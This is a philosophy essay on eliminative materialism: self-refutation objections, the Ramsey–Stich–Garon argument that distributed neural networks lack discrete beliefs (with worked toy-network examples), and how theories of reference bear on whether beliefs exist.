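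"Folk psychology" can mean the mechanism in people's heads that gives them these abilities. It can also mean the platitudes, or a theory that organises them. Stich and Ravenscroft call these the internal and external readings, and compare them to two views of grammar. Some linguists expect a grammar to describe rules that speakers have stored in their heads, while others expect it only to capture speakers' judgments about which sentences are correct.

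Whether the mechanism could be false depends on what it contains. Stich and Ravenscroft adapt Fodor's 1968 picture of a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by following a book of instructions. The little man who predicts behaviour might have one book of statements about how minds work and another of instructions for using them. The statements could be false. But he might have only instructions, which can be bad without being false. The mechanism might instead be a connectionist network, with no single well-motivated way to translate what it stores into sentences. Or it might work by simulation. The case with a book of statements is the only one in which the mechanism clearly contains a theory that could be false.

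So connectionism, which eliminativists hoped would support them, could deprive them of one of their targets. If people understand one another by means of a network like that, the network contains no false theory of mind. Eliminativists have a reply, because a set of instructions can presuppose something false. An instruction to heat a metal until its phlogiston has escaped makes no statement, but a chemist cannot follow it because phlogiston does not exist.

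The platitudes, by contrast, could be false whatever the mechanism turns out to be. Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that if simulation theory is true, eliminativists need only target the platitudes. But several equally simple theories might organise the platitudes, each with different underlying concepts, so there may be no single theory for an eliminativist to refute.

The distinction also weakens the argument from predictive success. Successful predictions are evidence for whatever produces them, which may not be the platitudes. If Fodor and the stranger from Arizona met at the airport because each simulated the other, their meeting shows that they make decisions in similar ways, but not that the platitudes are true of either man.

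How people understand minds is a separate question from what minds contain. "Anna thinks someone is at the door" is a claim about Anna, and it can be false whether the speaker reached it by theory, simulation or habit. Similarly, a water diviner may have no theory of why a rod dips and still be wrong that underground water is pulling it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminativism needs only the claims that the concept of a belief sets some requirements and that nothing comes close to meeting them. Neither claim depends on the theory-theory.

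Simulation theory may even support the existence of beliefs, since its usual version describes decision-making that takes beliefs and desires as inputs. Confirming that description would confirm that they exist. But, as the encyclopedia notes, the real inputs could be other states that people mistake for beliefs and desires. Only research on decision-making could settle this, so the objection does not rule out elimination in advance. It does oblige eliminativists to show that the requirements they call unmet belong to the ordinary concept of belief, rather than to a theory that philosophers attribute to ordinary people.

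### Can anyone deny that there are beliefs?

The charge that eliminativism refutes itself is older than the name. C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that anyone who says that there are no mental states thinks people have misjudged the matter, and a misjudgment is a mental state. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, sets out a simple version of the argument:

1. An eliminativist says, and means it, that beliefs do not exist.
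2. She must then believe what she has said.
3. Her own position therefore requires at least one belief to exist.
4. Her position is therefore incoherent.

The sentence "There are no beliefs" does not contradict itself, since it was presumably true four billion years ago, before anything on earth could think. If there is a contradiction, it comes from saying the sentence, as it does when someone says aloud, "Nobody is speaking." That would still be a serious problem, because nobody can say "Nobody is speaking" aloud and be right.

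The argument therefore depends on the step from 1 to 2. Devitt objects that this step assumes what the eliminativist denies. The eliminativist rejects the usual description of people who speak sincerely, including herself, and thinks some other account will explain what she is doing when she speaks. Patricia Churchland gave a similar reply in 1986, as did William Ramsey in 1991.

This reply is right about incoherence, but it goes too far if it suggests that the step from assertion to belief has no support. An eliminativist has to reject some premise of any valid argument that beliefs exist, so her rejecting a premise does not show that it is unfair. There are also ordinary reasons to think sincere assertion involves belief. For example, it sounds absurd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." John Turri argued in 2010 that eliminativism provides an exception. According to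 *A counterexample to Moore paradox assertions*, which summarises his argument, an eliminativist can without absurdity assert her doctrine and add that she does not believe it. That is what she would say if her view were true. Turri's case shows that the link between assertion and belief is open to challenge, but it does not explain what assertion would be without belief.

### The vitalist's complaint

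Churchland answered the charge of self-refutation in 1981 with a parody about vital spirit, an immaterial substance once supposed to make living things alive. In the parody, a vitalist argues that anyone who denies that vital spirit exists refutes themselves. If the denial were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit and so would be dead, and a dead speaker's words would be meaningless.

The vitalist mistakenly assumes that only vital spirit can make something alive. Churchland thinks his critics make the same mistake when they assume that only beliefs can make speech meaningful.

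One might object that belief seems more closely tied to assertion than vital spirit was to life. People could recognise living things by their breathing, warmth and growth before they had any theory of life, so vital spirit only explained something they could already identify. But the usual way to tell a lie from an honest mistake is to ask what the speaker believed. In reply, people can also identify most assertions without mentioning beliefs. Assertions are utterances that listeners rely on for information, and listeners blame the speaker if the information is wrong. A convinced vitalist would also have said that spirit was part of the idea of being alive.

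The parallel holds well enough for Churchland's purpose. In 1800 nobody could explain life by chemistry, but people who denied vital spirit were right, and they did not contradict themselves just because they lacked a replacement theory. However, the parody gives no positive reason to expect a replacement for belief. Churchland had only sketches of one, while opponents of vital spirit eventually had biochemistry.

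### Baker's demand for an account of assertion

In *Saving Belief*, Lynne Rudder Baker (1987) called the denial of belief "cognitive suicide". Eliminativists promise to replace belief with something else, and she asked what the replacement would have to do. It would have to distinguish assertions from other sounds people make, such as a cough or an actor's line, and sincere assertions from lies, without mentioning the content of anyone's mental states. We ordinarily define lying in terms of belief, as saying what one believes to be false, usually to make someone else believe it.

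Eliminativists need an account of evidence, as well as of speech, that doesn't rely on beliefs. They appeal to experiments, and people ordinarily say that an experiment supports a theory if it gives them good reason to believe the theory. Slagle (2020), in *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self‐Defeating*, goes further, arguing that even contemplating eliminativism uses the categories it rejects.

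Devitt accepts much of Baker's demand. He thinks that an eliminativist must provide a very strong argument against folk psychology and another way to describe, explain and predict what people think and say, and that no eliminativist has come close to providing either. But he thinks Baker moves without justification from saying that eliminativism is implausible to saying that it is incoherent. He also rejects the idea that the eliminativist must regard all talk, including her own, as gibberish. Because talking is distinct from the folk theory of talking, a person can give up the theory and continue to talk.

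That verdict on Baker's argument seems right. The argument gives a good reason to doubt eliminativism as long as there is no account of assertion without belief. But this reason would disappear if someone produced one, so it cannot show in advance that nobody will.

### Boghossian's argument from truth conditions

Paul Boghossian gave a more sophisticated argument in 1990. A belief has a content that can be true or false, so if nothing has content, there are no beliefs. Boghossian argued that someone who denies that thoughts have content must also deny that sentences do, because the strongest arguments against content apply equally to both. That means denying that sentences have *truth conditions*. A sentence's truth condition is how the world would have to be for it to be true. For example, the German sentence "Es regnet" has the truth condition that it is raining.

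People make claims like this one about sentences all the time, and a person who denies content has to say what is wrong with them. One answer is that they are all mistaken:

every sentence of the form "S has the truth condition that *p*" is false

Littlejohn (2009), in *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers, explains the difficulty. If these sentences are false, they must have truth conditions, but according to the view, no sentence has any. The view therefore implies that the same sentences both have and lack truth conditions.

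Another answer is that claims about truth conditions do not try to state facts. A. J. Ayer held a similar view about ethics, on which "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval and describes nothing. Boghossian thought that this answer fails too, and his reason depends on a distinction between two conceptions of truth. On a *deflationary* conception, calling a sentence true just asserts the sentence. The word "true" is still useful, because someone who has forgotten what Goldbach's conjecture says can endorse it by calling it true. On a *robust* conception, truth is a real property of sentences and helps explain how language and thought work.

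Boghossian then derived a contradiction. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on its truth condition, so if "has the truth condition that *p*" names no real property, neither does "true". But on this view, claims about truth conditions are neither true nor false. They are ordinary declarative sentences, and on a deflationary conception of truth every such sentence can be true or false. So the view also requires a robust conception, on which "true" does name a real property.

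Devitt and Rey (1991), in *Transcending Transcendentalism*, answered both parts of the argument by keeping the two notions of truth apart. The eliminativist can say:

"S has a robust truth condition" is always false in the deflationary sense

This is only another way of saying that nothing has a robust truth condition. She would contradict herself only if she said that such sentences are *robustly* false, which she has no reason to say. According to Devitt and Rey, Boghossian conceded that his original argument against the first answer had failed, though he offered a new one.

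They also reject the second step of Boghossian's argument against the other answer. He infers that anyone who says some sentences lack robust truth conditions must think "robustly true" names a real property. But an atheist can say that nothing is divine without implying that "divine" names a real property.

Wright instead accepted both steps, but argued that they conflict only if it is a robust fact whether a sentence can be robustly true. Someone who thinks there are no facts about content cannot accept that condition, because what kind of truth a sentence can have depends on its content. Boghossian had insisted that there is only one concept of truth, but Wright found no good argument for that claim in Boghossian's paper. Barrio (1996), in *Trascendentalismo, contenido semático y verdad*, also concluded that Boghossian's argument is invalid.

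These replies succeed, but they limit what an eliminativist can say. She can still say that neuroscience is true and folk psychology false, if she means only that there are neurons and no beliefs, but she cannot explain why a scientific theory works by saying that its sentences correspond to the world.

Some eliminativists have considered replacing truth with a more practical measure of a theory's worth. The blog post *more clarifications on eliminativism* (2006) points out that this could weaken their case. Dennett had defended folk psychology as useful while denying that it was ultimately true. If usefulness is the highest standard that any theory can meet, no defence could be stronger than his. An eliminativist could reply that neuroscience will prove more useful, but that is a prediction, and so far folk psychology is far more useful in daily life. An eliminativist does better to keep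 deflationary truth, which lets her deny that beliefs exist without first comparing their usefulness with anything else.

### What could take the place of belief in speech

Baker's demand is the part of the self-refutation objection that survives, and a reply to it might run as follows. Suppose rain on the window puts a woman into some inner state, which makes her pick up her umbrella and say "It's raining" when a friend asks about the weather. Her utterance differs from a cough because it comes from a state that tracks the weather, and because her friend will act on it. She speaks sincerely if the same state controls both what she says and what she does. If she says "It's dry" and then takes her umbrella, her words do not match her actions, which is one sign of a lie. If she says "It's raining" because a neighbour's garden hose wet the window, she has made an honest mistake.

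The inner state this account describes looks very like a belief, though the account does not use the word. Perception causes it, it guides the woman's actions together with what she wants, she expresses it when she speaks sincerely, and it is wrong if there is no rain. Those are most of the typical causes and effects by which philosophers define belief. An eliminativist who offered this account would have come close to showing that beliefs exist under another name.

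The eliminativist's replacement theory must therefore explain the difference between sincere speech, lies and mistakes without appealing to any state that plays the role of the belief that it is raining, even under a new name. The most direct way to show that this is possible would be to describe a working system that answers questions correctly without a separate state behind each answer.

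## 1990: the argument that distributed networks contain no beliefs

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small neural network to classify sentences about animals as true or false. They found no separate state in the network behind each answer, and argued that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs. Stich had already suggested something similar in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on the leading connectionist Paul Smolensky.

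Ramsey and colleagues argued that if a certain family of networks is the right model of human belief and memory, then eliminativism is true. They did not argue that these networks are the right model, and thought it too early to tell. They based the conditional claim on two premises, that folk psychology requires beliefs to be separable in certain ways and that nothing in the networks is separable in those ways.

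### Henry's keys and Clouseau's butler

According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology is committed to *propositional modularity*, the claim that propositional attitudes are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help to cause other attitudes and, ultimately, behaviour.

A state is semantically interpretable if it has a content, as the folk laws about belief assume.

A state is *functionally discrete* if a person can gain, lose or use it on its own. Suppose that Henry wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. This story makes sense, so people seem to think that someone can lose a single belief. Ramsey and colleagues allow that Henry could never have had this belief without many others about cars, keys and refrigerators, and that gaining one belief often means gaining others.

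The story can't be quite right if taken strictly. If Henry no longer believes that his keys are in the refrigerator, he also no longer believes that he must open it before he can drive anywhere. But he may never have considered that consequence, in which case the belief was only tacit. A defender of the example can say that Henry lost one stored belief, along with whatever he would have inferred from it.

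In one example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Folk psychology assumes that one of these possibilities is true, even if nobody can find out which. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich calls this assumption the principle of individual efficacy.

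Desires work the same way. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. She might go there only because she wants to talk to him, even though she would have gone for the e-mail if he had been away.

Critics questioned whether folk psychology requires so much. Corbi (1993) argues in *Classical and Connectionist Models* that it treats beliefs as partly interdependent and only somewhat discrete. Stich (1994) himself concedes in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* that philosophers had been settling such questions without experiments. He points out that experiments on folk physics had produced surprising results about what ordinary people think, and he expects the same of folk psychology. The Clouseau case is harder to give up than the Henry case, because people explaining everyday actions constantly distinguish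 the reason someone acted on from other reasons they merely had.

### Which networks the argument covers

Most models of memory before connectionism fit propositional modularity easily. In the 1970s, for example, the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian modelled memory as a *semantic network*, in which each stored proposition has its own node with labelled links to concepts. Deleting the node for "cats have paws" removes that proposition without affecting the others. A search through the network can also finish without reaching that node, in which case the proposition played no part in the result.

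Some neural networks fit it too. If one unit stands for dogs and another for fur, a strong positive connection between them might represent the proposition that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues set such networks aside and restricted their argument to networks that meet three conditions:

- The network stores information so widely across its weights and biases that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition.
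- Its hidden units, which lie between input and output, do not stand for recognisable things or properties. Smolensky called such networks *subsymbolic*.
- Its designers offer it as a model of thinking itself, and not as an account of the machinery on which some other model runs.

The argument needs the condition about thinking because a network might be only the brain's way of running a program that stores sentences, as in Pylyshyn's comparison with a computer's circuits. In that case, the beliefs could be in the program. The argument counts against the existence of beliefs only if the network is an alternative to the semantic network as an account of memory.

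### Networks A and B

As an example, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. The input for each sentence is 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false".

The training set contained ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network with backpropagation, a standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce errors. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

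Network A also correctly classified sentences outside its training set. It classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. In the training sentences, cats and dogs both had fur, paws and fleas, and dogs had legs but no scales, so the network had apparently extended to cats what it had learned about dogs.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A, but added one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add one node. The weights of Networks A and B differed in many places throughout, and the researchers could not match any of these differences to the added proposition.

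This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because backpropagation usually starts from random weights, and two networks trained on identical sentences can end up with different weights throughout. A better test would be to start from the trained Network A and look for a change that adds "Fish have eggs" without changing the other sixteen answers.

### Three conclusions

Ramsey and colleagues drew three conclusions from these networks, and each needs its own assessment.

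Network A has no discrete part for each proposition. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each of them helps to store many propositions. No group of weights belongs to "Dogs have fur" alone, but there might still be a way to change all the weights together so that only the answer to "Dogs have fur" changes. Henry's case requires only that his belief can disappear by itself, even if it has no place of its own in his head.

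They also concluded that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition helped produce an answer. If Clouseau's memory were like Network A, there would be no fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train. This would be more damaging than the lack of discrete parts, because it would undermine ordinary claims about why people do things.

Andy Clark suggested that one can identify the belief a person acted on by asking whether they would have acted the same way without it. Stich replied with the Clouseau case. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the train belief did nothing. Stich is right that this simple test fails when a person has a spare reason. But it also fails for semantic networks, where there is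 clearly a fact about which belief was used, so its failure does not show that there is no such fact in Network A.

They also conclude that networks storing the same information do not form a natural class when described in terms of weights and units. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would indefinitely many others with different weights. Psychology, however, treats people who share a belief as a class with its own laws. Memory researchers assume, for instance, that someone who is told that a policeman arrested a hippie will remember it with a certain probability.

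A functionalist can accept this description but deny that it matters, since different networks, like different kinds of hard drive, can perform the same function. If each network contains some state that plays the role of believing that dogs have fur, the differences in weights don't matter. If none of them contains such a state, the other two conclusions already establish that. Ramsey later moved closer to his critics on this point and offered a revised version of the argument.

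### Hidden codes, activation patterns and dispositions

Some critics complained that Network A is a toy model. Dennett and others doubted that anyone could train such a network on thousands of propositions. Other critics pointed out that Henry can learn where his keys are from one remark, without massive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues replied that they were defending only a conditional. If the networks are bad models of memory, the "if" part is false and the conditional is automatically true.

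The logic is correct, but a conditional that is true only for that reason gives no grounds to doubt that beliefs exist. The complaint about size, at least, is now out of date, because language models answer questions about far more than a few thousand facts using weights shared among those facts.

A more serious objection is that Network A might store propositions separately in a way that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, so that someone inspecting the memory would struggle to find it. Yet a person who understood the system could erase that sentence without changing the others.

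Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling out a hidden code of this kind, and that if someone discovered one, their argument "would be seriously undermined". They replied only that critics had to give some reason to think that such a code exists. That was a reasonable position in 1990, but it makes their case depend on nobody having found such a code, so research on how networks work internally could overturn it.

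Other critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each sentence has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. A network also has at most one such pattern at a time, while people have a great many beliefs at once. Activation patterns therefore can't be dispositional beliefs, but they could still be occurrent ones.

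The critics could then say that a dispositional belief is the network's lasting tendency to produce a certain pattern when it receives a certain sentence. Network A would believe that dogs have fur even while idle, just as a sugar lump is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that these tendencies last but denied that they are separate causes. They argued that the same weights produce all of them, so it makes no sense to say that the tendency concerning the hotel affected Clouseau's conclusion while the tendency concerning the train did not.

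### Shared weights and separable facts

Whether facts that share all their weights can be separate is partly a question of mathematics, and a network even smaller than Network A shows that they can. This one has four inputs, one output, no hidden units and no bias, so the output is just the weighted sum of the inputs. Let 1 mean that a clue counts against the butler and −1 that it counts in his favour. The network has to store what three clues show:

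hotel: (1, 1, 1, 1) → 1

gardener: (1, 1, −1, −1) → −1

train: (1, −1, 1, −1) → 1

These inputs do not overlap, in the sense that multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero. Suitable weights are then easy to find. Multiply each input by its target, add the three results together, and divide by four:

weights = (1, −1, 3, 1)/4

The output for the hotel is (1 − 1 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1, and the same calculation gives −1 for the gardener and 1 for the train. Storage is distributed, since each fact raised or lowered every weight by a quarter, and changing any one weight would alter all three outputs.

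Now add (1, 1, −1, −1)/4 to the weights, which cancels what the gardener's clue contributed:

new weights = (2, 0, 2, 0)/4

The outputs for the hotel and the train are still exactly 1, but the output for the gardener is now 0, midway between the two possible answers. The network has lost one fact and kept the others, as Henry did.

One can also calculate which stored fact an output depends on. Given the hotel input, the original network outputs 1, all of it from the stored hotel fact. The contributions of the other two facts cancel out, even though all four weights are in use. Given the train input, the whole output comes from the train fact. An input of (1, 0, 1, 0), midway between the two, again gives 1, with half coming from each fact. So the same verdict against the butler can depend on the hotel fact, the train fact or both, and in this network the calculation gives a definite answer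 each time.

Now suppose that the inputs overlap. The gardener's input is (1, 1, 1, −1), which shares three of its four entries with the hotel's and three with the train's. The recipe for the weights then fails, giving outputs of 0.5 for the hotel, 0 for the gardener and 0.5 for the train. Training that corrects errors can still reach weights that work, such as (0.5, −1, 0.5, 1). But adding a quarter of the gardener's input to these weights to remove the gardener's fact now also raises the outputs for the hotel and the train from 1 to 1.5.

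A clean removal is still possible in this case. Adding (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5) brings the gardener's output to 0 and leaves the other two at 1, but finding this change requires taking the other inputs into account too. If a network of this kind has to store more facts than it has weights, some of them cannot be changed alone, because the answers to the others determine them.

Overlap is also useful, because it lets a network generalise. "Cats have legs" shares digits with sentences in Network A's training set, so the weights that produce the right answers for those sentences also affect the answer for this one. In the small network with no overlap, the new input (1, −1, −1, 1), which does not overlap with the three stored inputs, gives an output of 0, so the network has learned nothing about it. A system that kept every fact separate would be poor at inferring new facts from old ones.

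The small network is a counterexample to the general inference that facts stored in shared weights must be inseparable. It does not show that Network A contains separate beliefs, because Network A's inputs overlap heavily and the contributions of stored facts do not simply add up once they pass through its hidden units. The small network has no hidden units, so it also falls outside the family of networks that Ramsey and colleagues described.

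### Replies from Clapin, Forster and Saidel

Hugh Clapin objected in 1991 that the argument relies on the lack of easily identifiable symbols in Network A. He held that one can grant this lack and still accept that people have beliefs, and that networks of this sort could supplement folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues required only separable states with contents, not symbols. But Clapin's objection has some force against their evidence, because their main reason for denying that Network A has such states was that none were apparent in its weights.

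In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel directly attacked the inference from shared weights. They attributed to Ramsey and colleagues the idea that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. As a counterexample, they offered their own network in which distributed representations were supposed to act as separate causes.

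Ramsey replied that no part of their network is both really distributed and really separate in its action. One could try the same reply on the butler network. The gardener's fact contributes (−1, −1, 1, 1)/4, which is distributed because it affects every weight. But the network holds only the four totals, which can be divided into three contributions in infinitely many ways, so one might doubt that the gardener's contribution is a real state of the network.

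This division is preferable to the others because each contribution controls the answer to one stored input and has no effect on the answers to the other two. This is a fact about how the network works, which is what functional discreteness concerns. Henry's case does not support the further requirement that each belief have a separate physical item.

### The argument in reverse

A person who is sure that beliefs exist can accept the conditional that if these networks were the right model of the mind, there would be no beliefs, and conclude that the networks are not the right model. Corbi calls this an "inverted reading". Ramsey and colleagues anticipated it, and predicted that Fodor and Pylyshyn, two prominent critics of connectionism, would welcome their conditional.

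The reversed argument is only as strong as the evidence that people have functionally discrete beliefs. Everyday success in predicting behaviour is some evidence that people have beliefs, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are functionally discrete. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs a separate reason to reject the networks as models of the mind.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can explain thought only by implementing a *classical* system, which manipulates symbols as a digital computer does. Their reason was the *systematicity* of thought. Someone who can think that Anna is tired and that Ben is hungry can also think that Anna is hungry and that Ben is tired. A classical system has this ability because it builds thoughts out of parts that it can recombine, whereas a neural network need not have it.

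If they were right, the conditional would not threaten beliefs. The argument would not apply to a network that implements a classical system, because such a network does not compete with that system. Any other network would be a poor model of thought, so its lack of beliefs would not be evidence about whether people have them. *Belief and cognitive architecture* (1992), by Ramsey, describes how the two disputes had become linked. Fodor used the plausibility of the classical view to defend beliefs, while Stich and Ramsey argued from connectionism to eliminativism.

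Network A has a little systematicity because its designers gave each animal and each property its own code, so any pair can form an input. That would not have satisfied Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why a thinker's own thoughts have recombinable parts.

In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) found a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning. If it worked, it would show that no network could have thoughts built from parts, not even one that implements a classical system, but Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that such networks are possible. Chalmers said they made this mistake because they underestimated how much distributed representations differ from local ones.

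Later networks have weakened the case further. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that write grammatically complex sentences and original computer programs, tasks long thought to require recombining parts. The models' designers did not build in the symbolic structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought necessary. The paper also discusses evidence that training on large amounts of text can teach a network to recombine what it knows in new ways. It leaves open how far these models actually process parts and wholes and how far they rely on useful but imperfect shortcuts.

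These results remove much of the independent support for the reversed argument, but they do not rescue the original one. A network might combine "Anna" and "hungry" correctly when processing a sentence without having a separate stored state for each thing it has learned about Anna.

### Networks whose activations last

The reply that activation patterns do not last was aimed at networks like Network A, in which nothing carries over from one input to the next. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and pass some of their activations forward. In a *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, memory cells can hold a value over many steps, and units called gates are trained to control when the value changes and when it affects the output. An LSTM processing a detective story could in principle keep a record that the hotel is closed through several sentences about the train, and that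 record might or might not affect a later answer.

That record is closer to the beliefs folk psychology attributes to Clouseau than anything in Network A is. But it normally lasts only while the network processes a sequence. An LSTM stores what it learned in training in its weights, and the earlier question of whether weights contain separable facts applies to them too.

About thirty years after the original paper, the question of whether LSTMs support the conditional led to a more limited eliminativism. On this view, connectionist cognitive science can do without folk psychology as a theory, but scholars in the humanities may keep using it as a rule of thumb. For the humanities, this amounts to a form of fictionalism.

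## 1991 to 1998: whether the verdict depends on how mental words refer

Even if Ramsey, Stich and Garon were right, and nothing in human memory has the properties that folk psychology gives to beliefs, it might not follow that there are no beliefs. People might have beliefs and be wrong about what they are like. Stich had assumed that a bad enough mistake about beliefs would mean there were none. In the 1990s he gave up that assumption, and with it his case for eliminativism.

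### Planets, caloric and phlogiston

Copernicus corrected serious mistakes about the planets, but he was describing the same planets as Ptolemy. Caloric, by contrast, was supposed to be an elastic fluid that flowed from hot bodies into cold ones, and physicists concluded that it did not exist when they came to explain heat by the motion of molecules. Chemists similarly dropped phlogiston once Lavoisier had explained burning by oxygen.

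Ramsey and colleagues call a change of theory *ontologically conservative* if scientists keep the things the old theory described, or reduce them to something in the new theory, as biologists did when they identified genes with stretches of DNA. The change is *ontologically radical* if scientists drop them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Savitt introduced this distinction in 1974.

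It is not obvious why the change was radical for caloric, since physicists could have said that caloric is molecular motion and that their predecessors were wrong to think it a fluid. Ramsey and colleagues found no general rule for telling radical changes from mere corrections. They suggested asking whether the new theory's entities seem "deeply and fundamentally different" from the old ones, and admitted that the answer would be a "judgment call". Their argument from networks to eliminativism therefore depended on a judgment call too, and a theory of how words refer seemed to offer a firmer basis for deciding.

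### Two accounts of what "belief" refers to

On a *description theory*, a word such as "belief" refers to whatever fits the theory in which people use it. David Lewis worked out the best-known version. Take the folk platitudes about belief, replace the word "belief" throughout with *x*, and call the result T(*x*). Then:

belief = the one kind of state *x* such that T(*x*)

If nothing fits T, the word refers to nothing. But fitting T cannot require every platitude to be true. If it did, Stich pointed out, a single mistake would show that there are no beliefs. By the same standard, hardly anything that current science posits would exist, since nearly every theory probably contains some mistake. He called this absurd result "pan-eliminativism". Lewis avoided it by requiring only that most of the platitudes be true.

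On a *causal-historical theory*, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, a word refers to the thing or kind of thing for which someone first introduced it. Other people then pick up the word and pass it on with the same reference. Suppose the story of Jonah began with a real man who never went near a great fish, and later storytellers added the fish. Most people judge that "Jonah" refers to that man, even though the best-known description of Jonah is false of him. In the same way, "belief" would refer to whatever kind of inner state people were responding to when they began to call one another believers, however wrong they were about that state.

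An imagined discovery shows how far apart the two theories are. Suppose neuroscientists establish that human memory works like a certain neural network, and that the network contains inner states of a single kind, which they call traces. Seeing rain produces a trace, and the trace makes a woman more likely to pick up her umbrella. In four other respects, traces are unlike beliefs:

- No sentence gives the content of a trace, because each one blends information about the weather, clothes and many other subjects.
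- Traces do not lead to further traces in the way that premises lead to conclusions.
- A separate system controls speech, so what people sincerely say often conflicts with their traces.
- Nobody can gain or lose one trace without changing many others.

Traces therefore fit two of six folk platitudes. If "belief" can refer only to something that fits most of them, it refers to nothing and the eliminativist is right. On the causal-historical theory, people were responding to traces all along when they said the woman believed it would rain. Beliefs then exist, and people were wrong about them in four ways. The two sides could agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether beliefs exist.

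The theories also differ over machines. If an artificial network contained states that fitted the platitudes about belief, a description theorist could say that it had beliefs. A causal theorist would first have to show that its states were of the same kind as the human states that people introduced the word "belief" to name.

### Lycan's liberal view

William Lycan, who had helped to define eliminativism in 1972, took the causal-historical side in 1988. He was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory of belief without concluding that there are no beliefs. In his view, the word *belief* "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". He expected it to refer to some information-carrying inner state that might have only a few of the properties people usually attribute to beliefs, and traces would fit that description.

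Ramsey and colleagues replied that this view is too generous, because a follower of Lycan could say that phlogiston exists, that it is really oxygen, and that chemists before Lavoisier were wrong about many of its properties. Papineau's *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996) raises a similar worry about "spirit possession", which might refer to psychological disturbance on a causal theory.

A causal theorist can answer by looking more closely at how people introduced each word. Philip Kitcher did this for Joseph Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air", and Bishop and Stich (1998) summarise his account in *The Flight to Reference*. Sometimes Priestley meant air from which the substance supposedly given off in burning had been removed. The phrase then referred to nothing, because burning gives off no such substance. At other times he meant the gas that he and his mice had been breathing, and then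 the phrase referred to oxygen.

So Lycan need not accept that phlogiston exists, but the answer weakens his own case. If people introduced "belief" as Jones does in Sellars's story, for something inside a person that resembles speech, the word refers to nothing unless people have something like that inside them. If they introduced it for whatever made the people around them act as they did, it could refer to traces. Nobody knows how the word came into use, and different speakers may use it in different ways today.

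### Stich's change of mind

Stich later said that Lycan had woken him from his "dogmatic slumbers". In 1990 he and his co-authors still thought that the right theory of reference must be stricter than Lycan's but less strict than a naive description theory. By 1991, in "Do True Believers Exist?", he had decided that there was no right theory for cases like this.

Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions about cases such as Jonah's, so Stich reasoned that a correct theory would presumably describe the unspoken rules behind those intuitions. But people developed these rules for everyday purposes, and the rules may not settle whether a word from a badly mistaken theory refers to anything. Stich suggested taking a theory one accepts, imagining its claims failing one after another, and asking at each step whether its main term still refers to anything. He found that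 most people who tried this had no clear intuition by the end.

Eliminativists say there are no beliefs because folk psychology is badly mistaken. But if he is right, and folk psychology is that badly mistaken, there is no fact about whether "belief" refers to anything, so "There are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

The evidence for this was thin, as Stich admitted. *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* (Cohnitz 2007) describes a small pilot study he later ran. People read what Democritus said about atoms, or what Mendel said about genes, alongside what scientists say now, and judged whether the earlier thinker was referring to the same things. After about a hundred responses, Stich found little agreement and dropped the project. That is some evidence against a widely shared rule, but it doesn't show that individuals had no clear view, since people who disagree may each be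 quite sure of their answer.

Stich gave another argument in 1991, meant to work even if people's intuitions did settle the question. The chain that connects the name "Rebecca" to his daughter is quite unlike the one that connects "quark" to quarks. He thought such chains have little in common except that people intuitively count them all as reference. One could define a slightly different relation, REFERENCE*, on which "believes that *p*" applied to many people even if it referred to nobody. He could not see why anyone should care about reference rather than REFERENCE*.

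John Searle and Christopher Gauker persuaded Stich that this argument proved too much. By the same reasoning, it would be pointless to ask whether black holes exist, yet physicists have good reason to ask that. Stich dropped the argument and came to think that the mistake was to turn a question about what exists into a question about what words refer to.

### From words to things

Bishop and Stich set out that mistake in general terms. A philosopher adopts a theory of reference, uses it to show that some word does or does not refer, and then concludes that the thing in question does or does not exist. The final step relies on a principle such as:

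*x* is a belief if and only if "is a belief" refers to *x*

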